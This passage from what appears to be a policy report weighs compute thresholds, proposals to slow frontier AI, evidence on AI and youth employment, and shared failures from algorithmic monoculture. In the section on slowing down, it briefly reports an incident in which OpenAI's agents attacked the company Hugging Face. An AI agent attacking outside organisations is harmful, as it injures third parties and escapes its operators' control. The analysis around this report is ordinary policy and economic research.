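This is a convincing defense of thresholds, but it assumes that governments adopt and enforce the other rules. Heim and Koessler include the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems in their example of the right way to regulate hiring and public services, but the EU has postponed that chapter.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend thresholds on different grounds. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. If a threshold wrongly makes a company register a harmless model, they think the extra paperwork is a tiny burden compared with the benefit of knowing which models exist. They accept that weak evidence can be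 a reason to delay a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

Their argument may be even stronger for structural risks. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers can't easily study AI's effects on society in a laboratory, so a government that waits for good evidence will tend to neglect those effects. One of the 15 measures they propose would make developers report periodically on how people use their most advanced systems and with what effects. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had such a requirement. But if a compute threshold determines who has to report, the regulator won't receive these reports on widely used models below it.

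### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, are more skeptical that AI needs special rules. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process in which people and organizations adopt those products and change how they work. Factory owners gained fairly little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized production around them. Similarly, a hospital might buy a diagnostic model in a week but spend years deciding who is responsible for its errors.

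If adoption is that slow, governments have time to use their existing tools. Labor law can govern how employers monitor and dismiss people, competition authorities can challenge mergers between AI companies, and medical and financial regulators can set conditions for AI in their industries. Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasize resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They prefer this to restricting who can develop powerful AI, partly because restrictions would concentrate the technology and create single points of failure.

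In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take structural risks seriously, including inequality, labor conditions and the decline of the free press. They stressed in a September 2025 follow-up that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

Casper and colleagues criticize the pair's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, for advising policymakers not to act on speculative estimates of future AI risks. The severe form of gradual disempowerment is a speculative risk too, so a government that followed this advice strictly might act on it too late. Building resilience partly addresses the criticism, since a good unemployment system or a healthy local press is worth having whichever forecast is right.

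Ordinary institutions could probably manage the job losses that many economists expect. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* (2026) contrasts Goldman Sachs's forecast that unemployment would rise by about half a percentage point during the transition with Dario Amodei's prediction of a 10% to 20% unemployment rate. In an American labor force of roughly 170 million, a half-point rise would put about 850,000 more people out of work, while a 20% rate would mean 34 million unemployed in total.

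Amodei nevertheless recommends fairly ordinary policies for workers in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to a Turkish news report on the essay, Yeniçağ's *Anthropic'in üst düzey yöneticisinden kritik yapay zeka çağrısı*, these include training grants, incentives for employers to avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. In the longer term he would consider a universal basic income. Anthropic published its proposals on job losses alongside a separate bill on testing frontier models, much as Heim and Koessler would recommend. Amodei's main worry about ordinary institutions is that they are slow, and in the essay he compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

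Institutions may also lack the information they need. Transformer quotes a Federal Reserve survey in which many businesses said that even modest use of AI would let them leave some jobs unfilled or skip a year of entry-level hiring. A law that requires notice of mass layoffs would not reveal either, because nobody is laid off. A labor ministry could see that fewer graduates were finding work, but it would need data from employers to tell whether AI was the reason.

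Other problems are not clearly any existing institution's responsibility. Employers that independently buy the same screening program have probably not broken competition law, even if they all reject the same applicants. A bank regulator can require banks to have a backup supplier, but no comparable agency oversees employers in general. Responsibility for protecting public knowledge is even harder to assign, because few people would want a government agency to supervise how citizens find out what is true.

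AI could also weaken the institutions that are supposed to manage it. American states pay unemployment benefits mostly from a tax on employers' payrolls. Suppose a state with 1 million workers collects $400 a year for each employed person and pays an average of $7,000 to each person who loses a job.

| Workers who lose their jobs | Tax collected | Benefits paid |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $380 million | $350 million |
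| 150,000 | $340 million | $1.05 billion |

States get through recessions with reserves and federal loans because most of the jobs come back. If AI took the jobs permanently, a state would have to find the money elsewhere or raise the payroll tax, which would make the remaining employees more expensive compared with AI.

### Slowing down to buy time

If institutions are too slow, governments could try to slow AI down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

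The statement doesn't mention jobs, monoculture, public knowledge or the gradual loss of human influence. Its signatories worry that AI will automate AI research, and that capabilities will then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They want the option of more time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the wording is deliberately ambiguous so that people with different worries could sign it. A signatory could count mass unemployment as an emerging risk, but the text doesn't commit the others to that reading.

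The signatories do describe a structural cause, saying that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The same kind of pressure makes a firm copy its rival's trading system. But the signatories apply this argument only to companies building AI, not to the much larger number of organizations that use it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more explicit about structural harm, listing "serious economic disruption" among the main risks of AI, next to loss of control and misuse. But he gives two other reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer. He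 also says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would allow more time for public debate.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that companies might have to slow down to give society time "to harden" around new levels of capability. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience, although they would expect slow adoption to provide much of that time anyway.

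The delays companies have announced or proposed are much shorter than a year or two. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes legislation that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. By comparison, ChatGPT's extra duties under the DSA will begin 15 months after its search feature clearly passed the user threshold.

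Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Under his approach, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. The required tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. A model that was safe in those areas could therefore be sold even if it was about to replace many bookkeepers.

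In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by calling for binding rules. With a market that large, however, a slower pace may not limit reliance on AI, because a company can train more slowly and still sell as much as it can of the models it already has. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI companies moved some of their effort from capabilities to safety, they would probably sell more AI and its use would spread further, which he regards as a good thing.

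### What would keep growing during a pause

If governments stopped all frontier training for two years but let companies keep selling their existing models, they would go well beyond Amodei's proposal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable". But if even a full pause would not slow a particular risk, a milder slowdown is unlikely to.

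A pause would slow the severe form of gradual disempowerment the most, because that form requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, and a pause would delay such models. The permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar might prevent it for longer. Neither measure would stop a hospital from dismissing its schedulers, since today's models may already be good enough to do their work.

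The pause's effect on labor displacement would depend on how much of current models' capability employers were already using. Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks in some kind of office work, but employers use it for only 5%, and that share doubles every year. It would reach 10% after one year of the pause and 20% after two, the same as without a pause. The lack of better models would not hold employers back until the third year. If employers were already using AI for nearly all of that 20%, the pause would start to protect jobs almost immediately.

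If adoption lags far behind capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a pause in training would probably do little for workers at first. A pause would help more if new abilities spread through the economy as soon as they appeared. Companies could also move chips from training to inference during the pause, which would make it easier to serve new customers.

Monoculture could grow or shrink during a two-year pause. More employers and agencies would probably settle on the few leading models, and any errors those models share might last longer if no new models replaced them. But smaller developers below the frontier could use the two years to catch up, which would give customers more suppliers. A pause that covered every developer would remove that benefit.

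Epistemic erosion would mostly continue during a pause, since people already use today's chatbots to write essays and to get answers without visiting websites. A pause might delay more persuasive models but would not bring back the readers a publisher has lost. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems except their economic and social effects.

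Amodei writes that in 2023 he saw little sense in a pause because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Safety researchers could now use it to study current models, which are capable enough to be worth studying. A labor ministry would also need a plan for that time. It could use the first year to get employers to report which tasks they had given to AI and which jobs they had stopped filling, and it could start without waiting for a pause.

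## Do job losses follow capability, adoption or compute?

A government that wants to slow job losses from AI needs to know what leads employers to cut jobs. If employers cut jobs as soon as a model can do the work, losses should appear soon after developers release better models, and a limit on training could delay those losses. If employers wait until they have bought AI and reorganized around it, losses should follow adoption at each firm, and rules for employers would make more sense. If the amount of AI labor matters most, losses should rise with the number of tokens employers use and slow down when tokens get more expensive. The case for an inference cap or a token tax is strongest in this last case.

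The explanations overlap, because nobody can use a model that doesn't exist or run one without computation. But capability, adoption and compute can increase at different times. Suppose a developer releases a model in January that can handle payroll, an accounting firm buys it in June, and the firm triples its use the following March, when the price falls. If the firm stops hiring payroll clerks in July, adoption is a better explanation than the model's release or the later fall in price.

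### What an exposure score measures

Researchers can rarely see those dates, so most studies rely on an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) describes one of the most widely used scores. Its creators used a language model to estimate which of an occupation's tasks would take at least 50% less time with generative AI, and the score is the share of tasks that meet this test. If AI could halve the time for 12 of a bookkeeper's 20 tasks, the score is 60%.

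Employers could use the time saved to cut staff or to take on more clients, so this does not mean that 60% of bookkeepers will lose their jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that employment in an exposed field may rise if lower prices attract enough new customers. For example, if AI halves the hours needed for a tax return and the firm sells three times as many returns, it needs 50% more hours of work.

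Exposure is also a poor guide to actual use. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, introduces a score that takes into account what people use Claude for. According to a summary by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, AI could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but only 33% showed meaningful use. They also point out that two firms with identical staff get the same exposure score even if only one of them has adopted AI.

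A standard exposure score is closer to a measure of capability than of adoption or compute. It can help show which occupations are losing jobs, but because it usually doesn't change over time, it can't show whether the losses followed a new model, a purchase of AI tools or a fall in their price.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known study to use these scores is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time American employees each month.

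The study found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. For every 1,000 young workers in each group at the start, there were therefore about 890 in the exposed group and 1,100 in the other at the end:

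890 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs than those in the least exposed ones. Base pay changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and stock.

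Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. Exposed occupations employ far more college graduates, who may have had problems unrelated to AI since the pandemic. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for education shrinks the difference to 9 points. That adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

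The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ most in education, health and public administration. The decline in white-collar industries therefore looks real, but the 19% gap probably overstates what has happened to young workers in general.

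### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by exposure to AI and to remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings. Software developers are near the top of both and electricians near the bottom, so researchers who measure only AI exposure could mistake the effects of remote work for effects of AI.

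Remote work could discourage firms from hiring beginners, who learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues and take up more of those colleagues' time. A firm that hires a trainee at a loss, expecting her to become profitable in two years, has less reason to hire her if she will need four.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with records of 243 million new hires, drawn mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job ads. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They first estimated the effect of each kind of exposure separately and then included both in the same calculation. In their firm-level results, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure changed the junior share of new hires by the following number of percentage points:

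| Exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |

Most of AI's apparent effect disappears once the calculation includes remote work. But the comparison may favor remote work, because Lambert and Schindler measured it from what employers offered in job ads in 2021 and 2022, while their AI score comes from a language model's estimates of what AI could do. Their simulations suggest that errors in the AI score would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole result. They also found that firms that had offered remote work went on to hire a smaller share of juniors, but they had no comparable data on which firms had adopted AI.

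When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the same measure of remote work, their 18-point difference fell only to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people mostly cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and file clerks. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method closely with the ADP payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and define young workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler use résumés and define juniors by job title and work history. However, the payroll estimate falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant when it is adjusted for remote work, education and interest rates together.

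Other research gives some support to remote work as an explanation. A New York Fed analysis found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from AI exposure.

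In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming uses a chart from Lambert and Schindler to argue that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler date the clear break to late 2022, so the chart may not settle whether the decline began before ChatGPT. Timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation, since remote work spread in 2020 and the gap in the payroll data was still widening six years later.

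### Why unemployment has hardly moved

Large job losses from AI might show up as higher unemployment, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, according to TechInformed. They did find signs of slower hiring among workers aged 22 to 25, though they describe the 14% relative decline as barely statistically significant. Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates.

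EPI's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. Workers without degrees are much less likely to hold jobs exposed to AI, so the problem does seem to be broader. AI could still be making the job market harder for graduates in particular.

A large drop in hiring for some jobs can also leave total employment almost unchanged. In the ADP sample, the exposed occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Combining the two groups gives:

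(0.57 × −11%) + (0.43 × 10%) ≈ −2%

Growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. A graduate who would once have become a junior analyst may have found work in a warehouse instead, which would still be a loss for her even though she is employed.

### Better models and a steady gap

The gap for young workers did not widen faster as models improved, which suggests that job losses do not closely follow capability. The gap had reached 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, or just under half a point a month. Over the next 11 months, while models got much better, it grew by another 4 points, or slightly more than a third of a point a month. Employers may react to a new model a year or two late, but losses would then depend on how quickly they adopted it.

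The earliest losses are also hard to explain by adoption. Only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, and recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before that. AI was probably not the main thing holding back young workers in early 2023.

### Firms that bought AI

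Evidence on adoption is stronger for the later period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their workers used Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest use. High-use states may differ in other ways, such as having more remote work, so this evidence is only suggestive.

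*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) measures firms' spending directly, using records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses and employs Stevens. It studies firms that hired freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT was released. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The firms that had relied most on freelancers also increased their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic the most.

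For each dollar those firms cut from freelance spending, they spent only 3 cents more on AI. The next group spent 30 cents more. Stevens treats this as evidence that AI replaced the freelancers at a much lower cost. But some firms may have dropped freelancers for other reasons, and he could not see what they spent on engineers to run the AI. The most dependent firms had also spent unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, so some decline was likely anyway.

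A second study using Ramp's data suggests the opposite for employees. Kharazian and colleagues linked AI spending to workforce records at 21,559 American firms and compared early adopters with later ones. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. The heaviest spenders initially averaged about $34 per employee per month, and the rest about $3.

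According to the study, employment at the heavy spenders was 10.2% higher over the two years after adoption than it would otherwise have been, and entry-level employment was 12% higher. The lighter spenders showed no clear change in employment, although junior workers' share of their staff fell by about half a percentage point.

AI probably did not cause all of this growth. The estimate for heavy spenders reaches about 32% after 18 months, which would be a remarkably large effect from fairly small spending on software. These firms were already growing quickly, and their employment had sometimes diverged from that of later adopters before they bought any AI. Two of the authors work for Ramp and the third for Revelio Labs, which supplied the workforce data.

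The results can still be compatible with the payroll study. Heavy spenders averaged 27 employees, whereas the ADP sample consists mostly of larger firms. A small company that uses AI well might hire three people while taking business from a large competitor, which then hires ten fewer. Studying only the small company would make AI appear to increase employment.

### How much AI or what kind of use

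Kharazian and colleagues also come closest to testing the compute explanation, because their measure of spending includes tokens, inference services and rented AI chips. The heaviest spenders grew, whereas they should have shrunk if more inference simply meant fewer workers. Spending is an imperfect measure of inference, though. A firm that pays $10,000 for a billion tokens one year and $10,000 for 3 billion the next has tripled its inference without spending more.

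Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined the volume of use, using the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies Claude conversations by occupation and by whether people hand over a task (automation) or work on it with Claude. On its own, heavier use in an occupation was associated with lower employment among young workers. But when the researchers considered the volume and type of use together, only automation had a statistically significant link with job losses. An increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with a fall of about 10% in young workers' employment, while the link with total use was weak. Use that assisted people was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

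AI output can grow faster than the amount of finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Counting digital workers by tokens could therefore greatly overstate how many programmers an employer can do without.

The data fit adoption better than capability or compute, but the evidence is not firm. Capability helps explain which occupations are affected, but the gap has not followed the pace of new models. Direct evidence linking the gap to the volume of inference is even weaker, and a convincing test would need monthly data on each firm's token use, the prices it paid and its hiring. Remote work and changes in education may also account for half or more of the gap that researchers attribute to AI.

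Job losses seem to depend more on what employers use AI for than on how much of it they use. An AI that suggests answers to a new call center agent may help her do the job sooner, but the company could use a similar number of tokens to answer customers without hiring her. It would owe about the same token tax in both cases.

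## Does relying on a few models cause shared failures?

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. Out of 1,000 qualified people who apply to all three, only one will be rejected by every employer if the employers' errors are independent, but 100 will be if the employers share one model.

Each employer wrongly rejects 100 people in both cases, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find no difference. With independent errors, 271 people get at least one wrongful rejection, but 270 of them pass at least one employer's screening. With the shared model, only 100 people get a wrongful rejection, but every employer rejects all of them.

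Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this effect, which they call outcome homogenization:

outcome homogenization = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ share expected if failures were independent

A value of 1 means people fail everywhere as often as chance would predict. The shared model in the example scores 10% ÷ 0.1% = 100. Dividing by the expected share keeps the measure from rising just because the models are inaccurate, but it can also make a rare problem look enormous. With ten employers, the expected share is one in 10 billion, so the measure would reach 10,000 if one applicant in a million failed everywhere. It therefore makes sense to also report the share of people who fail everywhere.

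### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

A shared algorithm can also leave employers worse off, even if it ranks applicants better than their own recruiters do. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both. The firms' recruiters make mistakes independently of each other, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those still available.

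Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm, and every ranking is either correct or exactly backwards. Recruiters get it right 80% of the time and the algorithm 88%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the two best candidates 88% of the time and the two worst 12% of the time:

(0.88 × 12) + (0.12 × 2) = 10.80, or 5.40 per firm

If both use recruiters, there is a 64% chance that both rankings are right and a 4% chance that both are wrong. The other 32% of the time, one firm hires the best candidate and the other hires the worst:

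(0.64 × 12) + (0.32 × 10) + (0.04 × 2) = 10.96, or 5.48 per firm

The table gives a firm's average result for each combination.

| | Competitor uses recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it and get 5.40. They would have got 5.48 if both had kept their recruiters. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but when it is wrong, both firms miss the best candidate. If the firms use separate recruiters and the first overlooks her, the second still has an 80% chance of hiring her.

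Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on a list is still better on average than the second name on the same list. A firm hiring second then does better with a new ranking than by taking the next name on the ranking already used. Second, that firm does better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking, because better people are then left to hire.

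The loss in the example is about 1.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than 89.6% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg) shows that, for any number of firms, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses for itself, provided that every ranking is more likely than not to put the better of any two candidates ahead. This limit is a worst case, not an estimate of typical losses, and it weakens if the rankings are biased.

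### Sharing less than a whole model

Companies that use different models may still share training data, methods, a vendor or a data center. Bommasani and colleagues tested some of these possibilities in a 2022 paper. When models shared training data, they reliably failed more of the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Systems were more alike when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final step than when they retrained the whole model.

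Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who argue that lenders' ways of assessing credit had converged before the 2008 financial crisis and then failed together when the economy changed. Software could have a similar weakness. If thousands of programmers accept the same insecure code from an AI assistant, an attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it in all of their programs.

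The best evidence on a shared vendor comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 of its current employees played. But applicants played mostly the same games for every job, and pymetrics reused their results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application they made through pymetrics during that time.

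Among people who applied to four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, they recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. On average, the models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If each position had independently rejected people at that rate, about 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second would have been rejected from every position. The researchers also found more people rejected from every position than expected by chance when they made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate.

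These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat. People who keep getting rejected have more reason to apply ten times, and some repeat applicants will have been scored by the same model more than once, since the 1,746 positions used only 555 models. A simulation avoids both problems. The researchers scored a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have to try 25 of the models that people with similar applications had tried before fewer than one in 1,000 failed them all. If the models were independent, 10 would be enough.

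The study can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, because it has no separate measure of how good the applicants were. Some people may have been rejected everywhere because they were poorly suited to every job they applied for.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public collections of results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. In the smaller collection, each question had three wrong answers, so models guessing at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed about 60% of the time. In the larger collection, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

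Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Employers that upgrade to more accurate models may therefore see more of the same errors, even if they use different suppliers.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A group of students would also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key would inflate the result too, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as making the same error. This would happen most often with accurate models. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less alike.

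Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate real résumés, then simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If their choices were unrelated, only 0.3% would get none:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Using different models helped a lot but still left out far more people than unrelated choices would have. Some of the 20% were probably poor fits for the job.

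### Similar answers to open questions

Models may also resemble each other when there is no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers and score how similar two answers were, with 1 meaning identical. On average, answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

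*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that two answers to the same request will look similar even if they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, which the original study treats as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study included human answers to the same requests, so nobody can tell how much more repetitive the models are than human writers.

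In the critics' own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors compared time to a river. The rest used a wide range of images, and prompts designed to increase variety did so. The models can produce other answers, then, although most users will probably see the common one. A common metaphor does little harm in itself, but a later section considers how getting similar answers might affect people's opinions and writing.

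### When several services fail at once

Using several models does not help if they all stop working. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about two hours of each other. Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The coding tool Cursor can use models from several developers, but it also had problems, which its maker blamed on the failures of Grok and Claude.

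SpaceX said that an outage at its Memphis data center had disrupted Grok, and apologized to its "compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. That could explain why Claude failed at about the same time as Grok. OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's problems, which began more than an hour later. Some users suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* says there was no confirmed evidence that a single outside supplier caused all three failures.

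Shared hardware and shared models cause different failures. Claude and Grok come from different developers, but a power cut could stop both if they run in the same building. Two hospitals that run the same open-weight model on their own servers would probably not go offline together, but the model could misread the same kind of scan at both.

### Would one good model be better?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. One of their suggestions is to combine several algorithms into a single better one. Suppose three independent models each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and all three employers adopt a combined model that follows the majority. It wrongly rejects an applicant only if at least two of the three models do:

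(3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Of 1,000 qualified applicants, each employer now wrongly rejects 28 instead of 100. But all three employers reject the same 28, whereas with separate models only one applicant would have been rejected by all three. The combined model makes far fewer mistakes in total, which may well outweigh the shared rejections if applicants can find work elsewhere. The improvement would be smaller if the original models shared many of their errors, as language models seem to.

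Hedden and Raghavan also point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm among employers changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. An employer with ten openings that rejects some good applicants will hire the next people on its list. This is a good answer to the claim that shared screening raises unemployment, but it works less well for loans or insurance. A bank that wrongly turns a customer down does not have to lend to somebody else, so a shared error can reduce the number of people who get credit.

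A shared algorithm may even help the people who do get jobs. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Those who were hired got jobs they liked more when every firm used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could choose between them. The firms did best with the latest model from each of several companies. Those models had more errors in common than models picked at random, but they were accurate enough to outweigh the shared errors.

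Human decisions are correlated too. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that hiring managers often want similar people and have similar prejudices. The pymetrics study reanalyzed an earlier experiment to check how much this matters. In that experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies, and the number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what would be expected by chance. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that real managers would agree on. Some of the companies probably used screening software too. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often separate human recruiters would reject the same real applicant.

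### Remedies for shared errors

An employer that buys a different company's model to avoid other employers' mistakes may still make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Buyers would need to know how often models fail on the same cases. Organizations that publish model rankings could report this fairly easily, since they already give many models the same questions.

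Employers could also add some randomness, which would help even if they all kept the same model. The philosopher Kathleen Creel favors this approach, according to Hedden and Raghavan. In the three-employer example, suppose each employer gives every rejected applicant a 20% chance of an interview anyway. The share of qualified applicants whom all three turn away falls by almost half:

10% × 0.8³ ≈ 5.1%

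This would be expensive for a large employer. The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications, of which about 1,000 were rejected, so a recruiter would have 200 extra people to interview. The employer could limit the lottery to applicants just below the cutoff, but that would not help good applicants whom the model scored very low.

Fallback systems address outages. A Forrester analyst quoted by ITPro recommends that companies use several models and plan for how to work without AI. A backup has to run separately from the main service and have spare capacity. If two equally large services each normally run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other would need 140% of its capacity to serve everyone. Companies would have to pay for chips that sit idle most of the time, and a strict cap on inference compute could make it harder to keep that spare capacity.

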